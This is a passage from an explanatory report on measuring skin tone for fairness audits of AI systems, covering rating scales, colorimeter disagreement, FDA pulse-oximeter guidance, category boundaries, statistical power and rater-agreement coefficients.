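The chart's background also changed the answers. People who saw the chart on white chose lighter colours than people who saw it on grey, by 1.1 steps on the CST scale and 0.7 on Monk's, or a little over 5 L* units in both cases. A colour patch looks darker against white, so people compensate by picking a lighter one. Every racial group preferred the CST scale on grey, but Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers preferred Monk's on white. The results of a survey that asks people which chart represents them best, like the one Google ran, may therefore depend partly on the background colour.

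### Rating other people's faces

The second study was closer to what annotators do. Cook and colleagues chose four Black and four White people, balanced by gender and with lighter- and darker-skinned members in each group. Three cameras had photographed each person on the same day. Each of the 1,523 raters saw one photograph of every person and matched the person's skin tone to a colour. Half the raters used Monk's scale and half used the CST scale.

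Raters corrected for most of the difference in brightness between cameras. Photographs of the same faces differed in lightness by about 23 L* units between the brightest camera and the darkest, but the ratings moved by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units. Raters evidently recognized when a photograph was dark and allowed for it, which removed about three quarters of an effect that software reading the pixels would have recorded in full.

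Raters were much worse at separating skin tone from race. At the same measured lightness, they rated White people 2.2 steps lighter than Black people on the CST scale and 2.1 steps lighter on the Monk scale, equivalent to 13.3 and 17.6 L* units. On the CST scale, the average rating was below 4 for every photograph of a White person and above 4 for every photograph of a Black person, even though some of the Black subjects were about as light as some of the White ones. The lightness of the faces in the photographs did not show this split, so it must have come from the raters.

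| Measure | Fitzpatrick | Monk | CST |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* units per step, own skin | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| L* units per step, photographs | Not tested | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Gap between Black and White raters, own skin (L* units) | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Gap between Black and White subjects, photographs (L* units) | Not tested | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| Consistency of ratings, by camera (1 is perfect) | Not tested | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

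The third row shows a smaller version of the same effect in the first study. White volunteers rated their own skin as lighter than Black volunteers with the same instrument reading rated theirs.

Adding raters would not fix this. Each photograph had about 250 ratings on each scale, and Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all shifted in the same direction. The ratings were also highly consistent, as the last row shows, because raters who share a bias agree. The main weakness is that eight faces are too few to establish how large the shift is in general, and something else about these faces could have enlarged or reduced it. They aren't the only evidence for the effect, though, since Cook and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perceived race changed how light a grey face looked.

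### Skin in the clinic

Weir and colleagues ran a similar check on patients' bodies at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The hospital has published the results as the *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, with 4,879 close-up images of skin. The study covered 1,329 patches of skin on 64 patients, recruited in roughly equal numbers from the six Fitzpatrick types. A dermatologist assigned each patient's type from a questionnaire about sun exposure. Two raters matched each patch to the Monk scale and to the 138-shade Pantone SkinTone Guide. Most of the patients also had colorimeter readings, and three readings of the same patch agreed almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is perfect).

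If a label captures skin colour, patches with the same label should have similar readings. Weir and colleagues plotted the patches by L* and b* and calculated how tightly each label's patches clustered and how well they separated from patches with other labels. On one index, where lower is better, Monk's scale scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. On a second index, all three scored close to zero, meaning that neighbouring categories overlapped heavily.

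The comparison is a little unfair to the Fitzpatrick scale, because each patient has only one skin type but the patches ranged from the abdomen to the sole of the foot. This problem doesn't affect the Monk scale, because raters judged each patch separately. The Monk scale performed best of the three, but its categories still overlapped.

The ITA values that the researchers calculated from close-up photographs showed little or no agreement with the colorimeter's (0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode). Human ratings were less affected by the use of photographs. Ratings made from whole-body photographs averaged 0.70 of a Monk step lighter than in-person ratings under ordinary white light, and only 0.15 of a step darker under polarised light. This fits with Cook and colleagues' finding that people can allow for a photograph's lighting, which a simple pixel average can't do.

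The choice of scale also changed which groups an AI system appeared to score differently. Weir and colleagues ran an open-source melanoma classifier on patients' harmless skin lesions and compared its risk scores across groups. The scores looked similar across all Fitzpatrick types except type VI. On the Monk scale, the exceptions were shades 8 and 9, where harmless lesions got higher risk scores, and the difference between groups grew much faster with distance along the scale than on the Fitzpatrick scale. These are early results from 64 patients. The set contained no known melanomas, so the results concern false alarms and don't show whether the classifier misses more cancers on dark skin.

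### When two instruments disagree

*Seeing Skin Tone Differently* casts doubt on treating colorimeter readings as the true skin tone. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), at the National Research Council of Canada, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same result when the experimenters repeated a reading. But ITA from the Nix averaged almost 36° lower than from the Delfin, which is enough to move many people into a darker class. One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type had a Nix reading that corresponded to type VI, the darkest.

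The distinction between reliability and validity also applies to the reference standard. The two devices' L* readings had a correlation of 0.98, so they ranked people by lightness almost identically. Their readings of a*, the redness that ITA ignores, had a correlation of only 0.36. Expressing the results as ITA makes the devices' disagreement look worse. When b* is 16, a drop in L* from 55 to 45 lowers ITA by about 35°, so a moderate offset in lightness near the middle of the range becomes a very large offset in the angle.

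The studies by Howard and colleagues and by Cook and colleagues both used only a third model of colorimeter. The Canadian results give no reason to doubt their main findings, which compare people with one another. Their exact colour matches are less certain, because a laboratory with a different device might have derived a somewhat different ten colours for the CST scale and measured different colour errors on the Monk scale.

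### Which colour an audit needs

Even an instrument that works perfectly may be the wrong standard for skin-tone ratings. Employers and police officers react to the colour they see, without knowing anyone's measured lightness (L*). Monk's slides report a schooling gap of 10.2 months between Black and White Americans aged 25 to 44, and a gap of 15.4 months between light- and dark-skinned people in another survey. If discrimination helps to cause such gaps, as Monk argues, ratings should capture how dark a person looks to others. People may see a Black face as darker than a White face that reflects the same light. If so, the two-step shift that Cook and colleagues found is part of what a study of discrimination needs to measure, and adjusting the ratings to match a colorimeter would make them worse for that purpose.

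That is a good defence of using perceived skin tone to study how people treat each other, but it doesn't extend to testing a camera, which responds to light. If annotators judge skin tone partly by race, their ratings reintroduce some of the racial classification that Buolamwini and Gebru tried to avoid by using skin type.

Perceived skin tone also depends on who is rating it. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated photographs of 90 patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, who had also described their own skin tone. The annotators tended to rate patients who called themselves dark as lighter than they had said, and those who called themselves light as darker. The annotators' ratings are probably the better guide to how strangers will treat someone, but a developer who wants people to feel represented in a dataset has more reason to ask them.

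For software that works on photographs, the construct could also be the colour of the skin in the image. A face classifier receives pixels, so a badly underexposed portrait of a light-skinned person may be as difficult for it as a portrait of someone darker. The 38-unit variation between photographs of one person is noise if the construct is that person's skin, but a real difference if it is the skin colour in the image, and a colorimeter reading from the person's cheek would miss that difference.

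L*, a* and b* describe colour as the human eye responds to it, so they can't predict how a camera will record skin. Wueller, writing about an international standards group's work on skin tones for camera testing, explains that most cameras respond to the spectrum differently from the eye. Two surfaces that match for a person may therefore differ for a camera. Engineers need to know how much light real skin reflects at each wavelength, as well as having a test chart with patches of the correct colour.

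### Pairing a chart with an instrument

Monk advises collecting both skin-tone ratings and instrument readings, since they may pick up different causes of a device's errors. US regulators have proposed doing this for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through part of the body, usually a fingertip. Laboratory studies suggest that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low. In guidance from 2013, the regulators asked manufacturers to test at least ten people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". Monk quotes this rule in a set of slides and asks who counts as darkly pigmented.

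The Food and Drug Administration responded in January 2025 with a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends at least 150 participants. Staff would match each person's forehead to the Monk scale and measure it with a colorimeter to calculate ITA. The manufacturer would sort people into three groups by Monk shade (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10), with at least a quarter of participants in each. At least half of the darkest group would also need an ITA of −50° or below.

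The last rule keeps a manufacturer from filling the darkest group, which covers three shades, with people from its lighter end. Raters could also do this by accident, since a two-step shift like the one Cook and colleagues found is enough to move someone from shade 6 to shade 8.

The analysis also uses both measures. At blood oxygen levels above 85%, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two Monk groups, and by less than 1.5 points across a 100° change in ITA, this time measured where the sensor touches the body. At levels from 70% to 85%, both limits are 3.5 points. For a fingertip device, the skin of the finger is closer to the physical cause of the error than the forehead is. A device that passed one test and failed the other would give engineers a clue about where to look for the problem.

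In the Canadian study, the number of people who met the −50° rule depended on how the researchers measured them. The line they fitted to readings from the two devices implies that −50° on the Nix corresponds to about −26° on the Delfin, so a manufacturer could satisfy the rule with noticeably lighter participants by choosing the Nix. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues suggest using several methods in parallel until somebody validates a standard one.

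The guidance is still a draft. In October 2026 the FDA put finishing it on a second-tier list for the coming year, as Nick Paul Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until it is final, the 2013 version applies, which lets manufacturers decide who counts as darkly pigmented.

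## How the number and placement of categories limit an audit

The FDA's draft guidance recommends rating skin tone on Monk's ten shades and then merging the shades into three groups for comparison. Auditors often merge categories so that each group has enough people in it. Merging can hide a disparity even when every rating is correct, but dividing people into smaller groups can make a disparity appear by chance.

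### What merging hides

Suppose a face classifier is tested on ten equally common skin tones. From the lightest tone to the darkest, its error rates are 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 12 and 20%. An auditor who keeps all ten categories finds a gap of 18 points between the lightest and darkest tones. If the auditor merges neighbouring tones into five pairs, the error rates become 2, 2.5, 3.5, 6 and 16%, and the gap falls to 14 points. With two groups of five tones, the rates are 2.4% and 9.6%, and the gap falls to 7.2 points.

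All three audits test the same classifier. Merging categories averages the people it serves worst with people in neighbouring categories, for whom it works fairly well. The 9.6% figure for the darker half doesn't match any of its five tones, because the classifier does better than that on three of them and worse on two.

An audit can also miss a gap entirely. A camera that overexposes light skin and underexposes dark skin might cause error rates of 10, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 and 10% across ten skin tones, ordered from lightest to darkest. The lighter and darker halves both average 4.2%, so an audit with two categories reports no disparity, although the error rate at either end is five times the rate in the middle.

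### What finer categories cost

Finer categories mean smaller groups, and small groups give noisy error rates. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a statistical test will usually detect is about

2.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the error rate as a fraction, which the formula treats as roughly the same in both groups, and n is the number of images in each group. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1−p). Dividing it by n gives the variance of one group's measured error rate, and multiplying by 2 accounts for the noise from both groups. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which the measured difference differs from the true one.

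The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Under the usual 5% significance test, a measured difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall below the threshold half the time. If the true difference is 0.84 standard errors larger, the measured difference exceeds the threshold 80% of the time, so the audit has 80% power and would miss the difference one time in five.

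With 1,000 images and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Categories | Images in each | Gap in the first example | Smallest difference usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 500 | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Five | 200 | 14 points | 6.1 points |
| Ten | 100 | 18 points | 8.6 points |

All three audits would probably detect this classifier's problem, although the formula is rough when the two rates are far apart. At 2% and 20%, the threshold for ten categories is nearer 12 points. But the errors in this example are concentrated in the darkest tones, which favours fine categories. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% on the lightest tone to 10% on the darkest, ten categories would show a gap of 9 points, barely above their threshold of 8.6. Two categories would show a gap of 5 points, more safely above their threshold of 3.9. Lafargue and colleagues' complaint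 that ten shades make bias hard to identify therefore holds for a gradual disparity but not for one confined to a few tones.

An auditor can also start from the difference they want to detect and calculate how many images to collect. At a 5% error rate, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 300 images per group, and a 3-point difference takes about 830. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes using the required sample size as a measure of bias, so a classifier counts as more biased when fewer images are needed to detect the difference between groups. By that measure, a classifier with error rates of 1% and 4% for two groups is much more biased than one with error rates of 40% and 43%.

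Groups in real image collections are rarely the same size, so 2/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, and the threshold depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested a system that recognises emotions on 2,864 faces. The paper's preferred method classed only 52 of them as dark. The system was right about 40% of the time. At that accuracy, the smallest difference an audit could reliably detect between those 52 faces and the rest is about 19 percentage points.

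Cabanas and colleagues sorted the same faces in two ways, by ITA and by a combination of lightness and hue, and compared the resulting gaps in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. The gap was 0.050 with ITA and 0.080 with the other method. They suggest that audits based on ITA may overlook disparities affecting darker-skinned people. That is plausible, but 52 faces are too few to establish it. For example, the system was right every time it labelled a dark face as disgusted, but it found only 20% of the disgusted dark faces. A single correct answer among five faces would produce both figures.

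### Where the boundaries fall

Two scales with the same number of categories can show very different gaps. Four of the Fitzpatrick scale's six types lie at the light end. A rough imitation using the ten tones from the first example would give each of the three lightest tones its own category, group the next four into two pairs, and combine the three darkest. The darkest category then averages 13%, and the gap is 11 points. Reversing the arrangement, so that the three darkest tones each have a category and the three lightest share one, restores the full 18-point gap.

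Both arrangements have six categories. The crowded one shows a smaller gap than the five even pairs did, so adding categories in the wrong place doesn't help. The right place depends on where the system fails. Fitzpatrick's crowding would be an advantage for auditing a system that performed poorly only on very pale skin.

Placement matters even more with two categories. Moving the single boundary from just after the lightest tone to just before the darkest widens the gap from 4.4 points to 15.6. Researchers don't agree on where that boundary should go. Thong and colleagues, in *Beyond Skin Tone*, call a face dark if its L* is 60 or less. Cabanas and colleagues generally require an L* below 37 and call everything from 37 to 67 medium. A face with an L* of 50 can therefore be labeled dark in one study and medium in the other.

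### Splitting a measurement at its median

An auditor with instrument readings doesn't need categories at all, but many researchers still convert a continuous measurement into "high" and "low" by splitting it at the median. Statisticians have objected to this for decades. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, show how much it costs when the measurement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and has a straight-line relationship with a normally distributed outcome. The split multiplies the correlation between them by

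h / √(ab)

where a and b are the shares of people above and below the cut, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. At the median, a and b are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the multiplier is 0.399/0.5, or 0.798. A correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32.

Splitting a scale at the median weakens correlations because everyone in the same half gets the same value. The average person in the upper half is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, but that half includes people barely above the mean and people two or three standard deviations above it. Two people just either side of the median, meanwhile, are put in opposite groups. An uneven split weakens correlations more. Separating the top 10% from the rest, for example, multiplies the correlation by 0.585.

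MacCallum and colleagues calculate that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding about 36% of the sample. In their simulated sample of 50, a correlation of 0.30 was statistically significant (p = 0.03). After the split, it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). Splitting can also raise a correlation by chance. This happened in 41% of 10,000 simulations with a true correlation of 0.10 and a sample size of 50, so a larger correlation after splitting doesn't show that the split was a good idea.

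Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that the information lost by grouping a continuous variable can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. If the variable is normally distributed, five equal-sized groups, each scored by its average, keep about 95% of its correlation with another variable.

These multipliers assume normally distributed data and a linear relationship, and skin-tone data may have neither. The lightness readings from Howard and colleagues' laboratory had two peaks, and splitting them between the peaks would weaken a correlation less than the formula predicts. When the relationship is curved, splitting can weaken the correlation far more. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, compared 612 people's health literacy with how accurately they read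 food labels. Splitting the literacy score cut the correlation from 0.30 to 0.14. Accuracy rose with literacy at low scores, levelled off, and fell slightly at the top, so the "high" group included both scores where accuracy was level and scores where it was falling.

### Adding hue to lightness

A light-to-dark scale puts people whose skin is equally light but differs in hue into the same category, no matter how many steps it has. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong and colleagues use software to distinguish them. The software finds the skin in a photograph, sorts its pixels into five clusters, and drops the two darkest to avoid shadows and facial hair. It then calculates lightness (L*) and hue angle from the remaining three. Cutoffs at an L* of 60 and a hue angle of 55° give four groups: light-red, light-yellow, dark-red and dark-yellow.

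In one collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of the faces were light-red and only 6% were dark-yellow. Thong and colleagues also point out that a dataset containing only Black and White people could cover the whole range of lightness but still leave out many Asian and Indian skin colours.

They then tested how Twitter's software cropped images by giving it 22,500 pairs made from 739 faces and recording which face it kept. They used the results to give each face an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Faces with light skin had about a 61% chance of being kept over faces with dark skin, and faces with red skin had about a 58% chance of being kept over faces with yellow skin. The ratings of light-yellow and dark-red faces did not differ significantly, although a light-to-dark scale would put those two groups on opposite sides.

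To test smile detection, Thong and colleagues used a face-generating program to change the skin colour in portraits, then submitted the edited portraits to commercial systems. Redder skin made the systems more likely to detect a smile. Microsoft's accuracy on unsmiling faces fell from 80.8% to 69.8%, and Amazon's fell from 93.7% to 86.4%. Lighter skin had a similar but smaller effect. Changing the hue barely affected gender classification. The program sometimes altered backgrounds or gaze direction as well. To limit this problem, the researchers compared the edited portraits with versions it had reconstructed without changing the colour.

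The face-verification results are weaker evidence that merging categories hides differences. A system called ArcFace, which judged whether two photographs showed the same person, scored 94.4% on dark skin overall, with 92.6% on dark-red skin and 96.8% on dark-yellow. Those scores correspond to 12 errors in 161 dark-red pairs and 4 errors in 124 dark-yellow pairs. The 4.2-point gap is below the detection threshold for groups that size, which is almost 8 points. Dlib, another system in the same test, made nine errors in each group.

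Adding hue also makes differences harder to detect, because some categories contain few images. In a sample of 1,000 images with the same mix as the celebrity photographs, only about 63 would be dark-yellow. At a 5% error rate, the smallest difference between dark-yellow and light-red faces that an audit would usually detect is about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as with ten equal categories.

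### Searching for the groups with the largest disparity

*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGroups, a method that uses the data to set the boundaries between groups. It divides the range of skin colour into small intervals and tries every way of joining neighbouring intervals into a chosen number of groups. For each arrangement, it squares the difference between each group's rate of some outcome and the overall rate, weights the result by the group's share of the population, and adds these values together. It then selects the arrangement with the largest total.

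With two groups, the total equals π(1−π) × gap², where π is one group's share of the population. π(1−π) is largest when the groups are equal in size, which stops the search from picking a tiny group with an extreme rate. In the ten-tone example, isolating the darkest tone gives the widest gap, 15.6 points. The method would instead group the two darkest tones, because they make up 20% of the population rather than 10% and their gap with everyone else is still 12.5 points.

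The main test used 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Shilova and colleagues trained a model to predict whether human annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". They used this label only as an illustration and warned that the annotations are known to be biased. The model predicted "attractive" less often as skin got darker. Splitting the faces at the usual L* of 60 gave two groups with rates close to the average, so an auditor might have concluded that the model was fair. Splitting them at the boundary FairGroups found revealed the disparity.

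The method also improved on Thong and colleagues' four groups, which are divided at a lightness of 60 and a hue of 55°. With those cutoffs, one group appeared to have an average rate. When the search moved the boundaries, the corresponding group's rate was about 20 points below average.

The paper's tables give the variance between the two groups as 0.045 for the usual cutoff and 0.079 for the one FairGroups found by searching. A variance of 0.045 would require a gap of at least 42 points, which contradicts the statement that both groups were near average, so the figures make more sense as standard deviations. Either way, the FairGroups cutoff showed a larger difference between the groups. Its advantage was smaller with six groups based on ITA (0.092 against 0.078 for the standard classes), as expected if placement matters most when there are few categories.

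Results from this method are harder to compare across tasks, because each task gets its own groups. Boundaries that expose a problem in a beauty filter may be useless for a pulse oximeter, and auditors could not track progress across systems if the "dark" group contained different people in each. This is a reason to report results for fixed categories alongside those found by search.

### Gaps that appear by chance

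A search for the largest disparity will always find one, a problem medical researchers know well from studies of tumour markers, substances whose levels may predict how a cancer will develop. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes the usual procedure, in which a researcher tries every observed level as a boundary between "high" and "low" patients, tests the difference in survival each time, and reports the boundary with the lowest p-value. Altman and Royston say nobody should ever do this. The reported result is often spurious, it exaggerates the difference, and its confidence interval is too narrow.

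*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of brain tumours, shows how searching for the best category boundary can mislead. The researchers found no association between one gene's activity and survival when they analysed activity as a continuous variable. Searching for the best boundary in one set of patients gave p = 0.0041, which would normally be strong evidence, but correcting for the search raised it to 0.094. In another set of patients, the best boundary suggested the opposite effect.

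Boundaries fixed in advance avoid this problem. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, notes that a split at the median or another percentile chosen beforehand doesn't introduce bias in favour of a positive result, though it does waste information.

Even with fixed categories, picking out the best and worst groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gap between them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of how much performance varies between groups overestimate the true variation. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate on every skin tone. In an audit of 1,000 images, chance alone would produce an average gap between the best and worst groups of about 1 point with two categories, 3.6 with five and 6.7 with ten. The detection thresholds given earlier are also too low for this kind of comparison,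 because they apply to two groups chosen beforehand. A simple correction for the 45 possible pairs among ten groups divides the 5% significance level by 45, which raises the threshold from 8.6 points to 12.6.

FairGroups is less exposed to this risk than the tumour studies, because it had tens of thousands of photographs and could only join neighbouring intervals. Shilova and colleagues also applied the boundaries from CelebA to 26,906 photographs from another collection. The CelebA boundaries scored 0.097 there, and boundaries fitted directly to the new photographs scored 0.101, so the CelebA boundaries were not due to chance in the first sample. An auditor with one small dataset could do something similar by finding the boundaries in half the images and measuring the gap in the other half, though each step would then have a smaller sample.

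An audit that doesn't search across subgroups can miss unfair treatment. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes classifiers that look fair on each of two attributes, such as race and sex, but are very unfair to a combination of them, such as Black women. The paper argues that auditors can check very large numbers of subgroups if the rules that define them are simple enough and the dataset is large enough. To check many groups, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the results vary by chance. They use it to calculate bounds on the disparities for all the groups at once. An auditor can then look for the group with the worst disparity, because the bounds already account for the search.

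Some researchers avoid category boundaries. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) fits a smooth curve to the probability that a classifier is correct at each skin tone. Where images are scarce, the curve uses neighbouring tones to make the estimate more stable. If it is flexible enough, it can also show a sudden rise in errors that a wide category would average away.

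*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) also treats tone as continuous. It calculates ITA for every skin pixel in an image and measures how far the resulting distribution is from the typical one in the training set. This identifies people with unusual skin tones whom a group average would hide. But the distance doesn't show whether a tone is lighter or darker than typical, so a patient with very pale skin and one with very dark skin can get the same value. An auditor would have to plot the classifier's errors against ITA itself to learn which of them it fails.

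## What rater agreement shows and what it leaves out

The calculations in the last section took each image's category as given, but a rater chooses that category, and a second rater may choose another. Careful evaluators have several people label at least some of the same items, then summarise how well the labels match in a single coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, complained that the literature offers so many coefficients that researchers are easily confused about which to use. The choice matters because the same ratings can score below 0.4 on one coefficient and above 0.9 on another.

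### Allowing for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one category is rare, as harmful replies usually are in tests of a well-behaved chatbot. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 90 | 4 |
| First rater: harmful | 4 | 2 |

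They agree on 92 replies. But each rater calls 94 replies safe and 6 harmful, and if they had handed out those labels at random they would still have agreed on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 88.7% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the raters get beyond that baseline:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

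Kappa is low because the raters disagree about the replies that matter most. Between them they flagged ten replies as harmful, but only two of those were flagged by both. If the second rater had marked every reply safe without reading any, percent agreement would have risen to 94% and kappa would have fallen to zero.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each category is as well as on how good the raters are. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones, making their mistakes independently. On a test set where half the replies are harmful, they agree 81% of the time and kappa is 0.61. On a set where 2% are harmful, agreement rises to 94% but kappa falls to 0.27, even though the raters' skill hasn't changed. Kappa could therefore fall because a developer's chatbot became safer.

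*Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (2026) used an AI classifier to assign Fitzpatrick skin types to published figures and compared some of its ratings with a dermatologist's. The two gave the same type 45.7% of the time and came within one type 90.7% of the time. But kappa was only 0.22 after the researchers merged the types into three groups. The paper gives two reasons for the low kappa. Light skin made up 81% of the comparison set, which raises the agreement expected by chance, and the classifier rated skin about 0.39 of a type darker than the dermatologist did. Only the darker ratings are a fault in the classifier, and kappa doesn't separate their effect from that of the mostly light-skinned sample.

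### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between types V and VI as no better than one between types I and VI. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two labels:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, a two-step miss costs twice as much as a one-step miss. With squared weights it costs four times as much.

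Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations by Experts*, asked three board-certified dermatologists to assign Fitzpatrick types to 320 photographs from dermatology textbooks. Any two of them chose the same type for 50% to 55% of the images and came within one type for 92% to 94%. The paper prints a full cross-tabulation of the first two dermatologists' answers, from which anyone can calculate all three versions of kappa. Leaving out the few images that one of them considered unratable, the results are:

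| Version of kappa | Penalty for a one-type miss | Penalty for a two-type miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Linear weights | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Squared weights | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |

All three rows use the same ratings. Squared weights give the highest figure because nearly all the misses were off by only one type, and squaring makes those count for very little compared with the large misses that chance would produce.

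How heavily to penalize disagreements of one skin type depends on what the labels are for. Someone checking whether a dataset contains any dark skin can tolerate labels that are off by one type. An auditor who reports an error rate for type VI alone can't, because the second dermatologist put 30 of the textbook images in that type and the first put only 13 there. A reader couldn't infer that difference from a coefficient of 0.82. A paper should at least name its weights, as Weir and colleagues did when they used linear weights to compare Monk ratings made in the clinic with ratings made from photographs.

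### An alpha of 0.935 from raters who usually disagree

Klaus Krippendorff developed another coefficient, alpha, for content analysis, in which people sort texts or pictures into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings were paired at random from the whole pool. The user decides how to measure the distance between two ratings. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes software that has built-in distances for each of Stevens's four kinds of scale and accepts any number of raters and missing ratings. This makes alpha convenient for large labelling projects, where few people rate every item. In the rare-harm example, if every mismatch counts as 1, alpha is about 0.29, the same as kappa.

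Skin-tone labels can have a high agreement coefficient even when annotators often choose different shades. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled 42,313 images of 3,564 people, and one annotator gave each person a shade on the Monk scale. Two more annotators independently labelled 1,000 of these people, 100 for each of the ten shades. All three followed a ten-page protocol that ruled out inferring skin tone from race or lighting, and they could see reference photographs next to the face they were rating. On average, two annotators chose the same shade for only 38.8% of people and came within one shade for 88%, yet alpha was 0.935, which the paper calls excellent.

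The arithmetic explains this, if the distance between two labels is the square of the number of steps between them. About 49% of the pairs differed by one step, which counts as 1. The other 12% differed by at least two steps, which counts as at least 4. Observed disagreement is therefore roughly 0.49 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or about 1. For labels spread evenly over n shades, the average squared distance between two labels picked at random is

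Dₑ = (n² − 1) / 6

With ten shades this is 99/6, or 16.5. Alpha is then about 1 − 1/16.5, or 0.94.

Alpha is high, at 0.935, mainly because the sample runs from the lightest shade to the darkest, and it's easy to tell shade 2 from shade 9. If the same annotators labelled people from only three adjacent shades, expected disagreement would fall to 8/6, or 1.33, and alpha would be only about 0.3. This approximation assumes that every label stays within the three shades and that observed disagreement stays near 1. If some labels fell in neighbouring shades, expected disagreement would be larger and alpha would be a little under 0.6. Unweighted kappa, which ignores how far apart two labels are, would be about 0.32 on the original ten-shade sample.

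Matias and colleagues had good reason to balance the sample they checked, since it would otherwise have contained few people with the rarest shades. But their survey of popular datasets found that most face collections are not balanced. The 0.935 is good evidence that the labels order people roughly correctly from light to dark across the whole scale. For an auditor who wants a separate error rate for each of ten shades, the 38.8% is more informative, because it means most people would be in a different group if someone else had labelled them.

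The team also trained a model, SkinToneNet, on these labels. For people it had not seen before, it matched the label exactly 43% of the time and came within one shade 87% of the time, about as well as a second human did. On Casual Conversations v2, a collection that other people had labelled on the Monk scale, its exact matches fell to 26%. Some of the drop is probably due to the different images, but a model trained on one annotator's labels also learns that annotator's habits, which raises its score when the same person labelled the test images.

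*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, by Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues, uses a sample that does cover a narrow range. Six raters sorted 1,871 mugshot-style photographs of African-American men into six tones. The researchers had corrected the colours and displayed example faces for each tone. All six raters chose the same tone for just 2.5% of the photographs, and for 51.6% their lightest and darkest answers were no more than one step apart. Unanimity among six people is much harder to reach than agreement between two, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from *Skin Tone in the Wild*. Still, for nearly half the photographs, the choice of rater could change the label by two or more steps on the six-tone scale.

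### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the spread between items with the spread between raters:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and random error)

Like alpha, the intraclass correlation rises when the sample is more varied, even if the raters are no better. Its versions differ in whether they count a constant difference between raters as error. If one person always picks a shade darker than another, the two still get a perfect score on versions that don't count it. Versions also differ in whether they describe a single rating or the average of several. Matias and colleagues reported 0.939 on a version that doesn't count constant differences. Alpha does count them and was nearly the same, so their annotators probably differed little in this way.

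The three annotators at the San Francisco veterans' hospital seem to have had more. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications on healthcare*, calculated several coefficients from their ratings:

| Coefficient | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ICC, average of three annotators | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, closest pair of annotators | 0.63 | 0.64 |
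| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weighted kappa, furthest pair of annotators | 0.29 | 0.30 |

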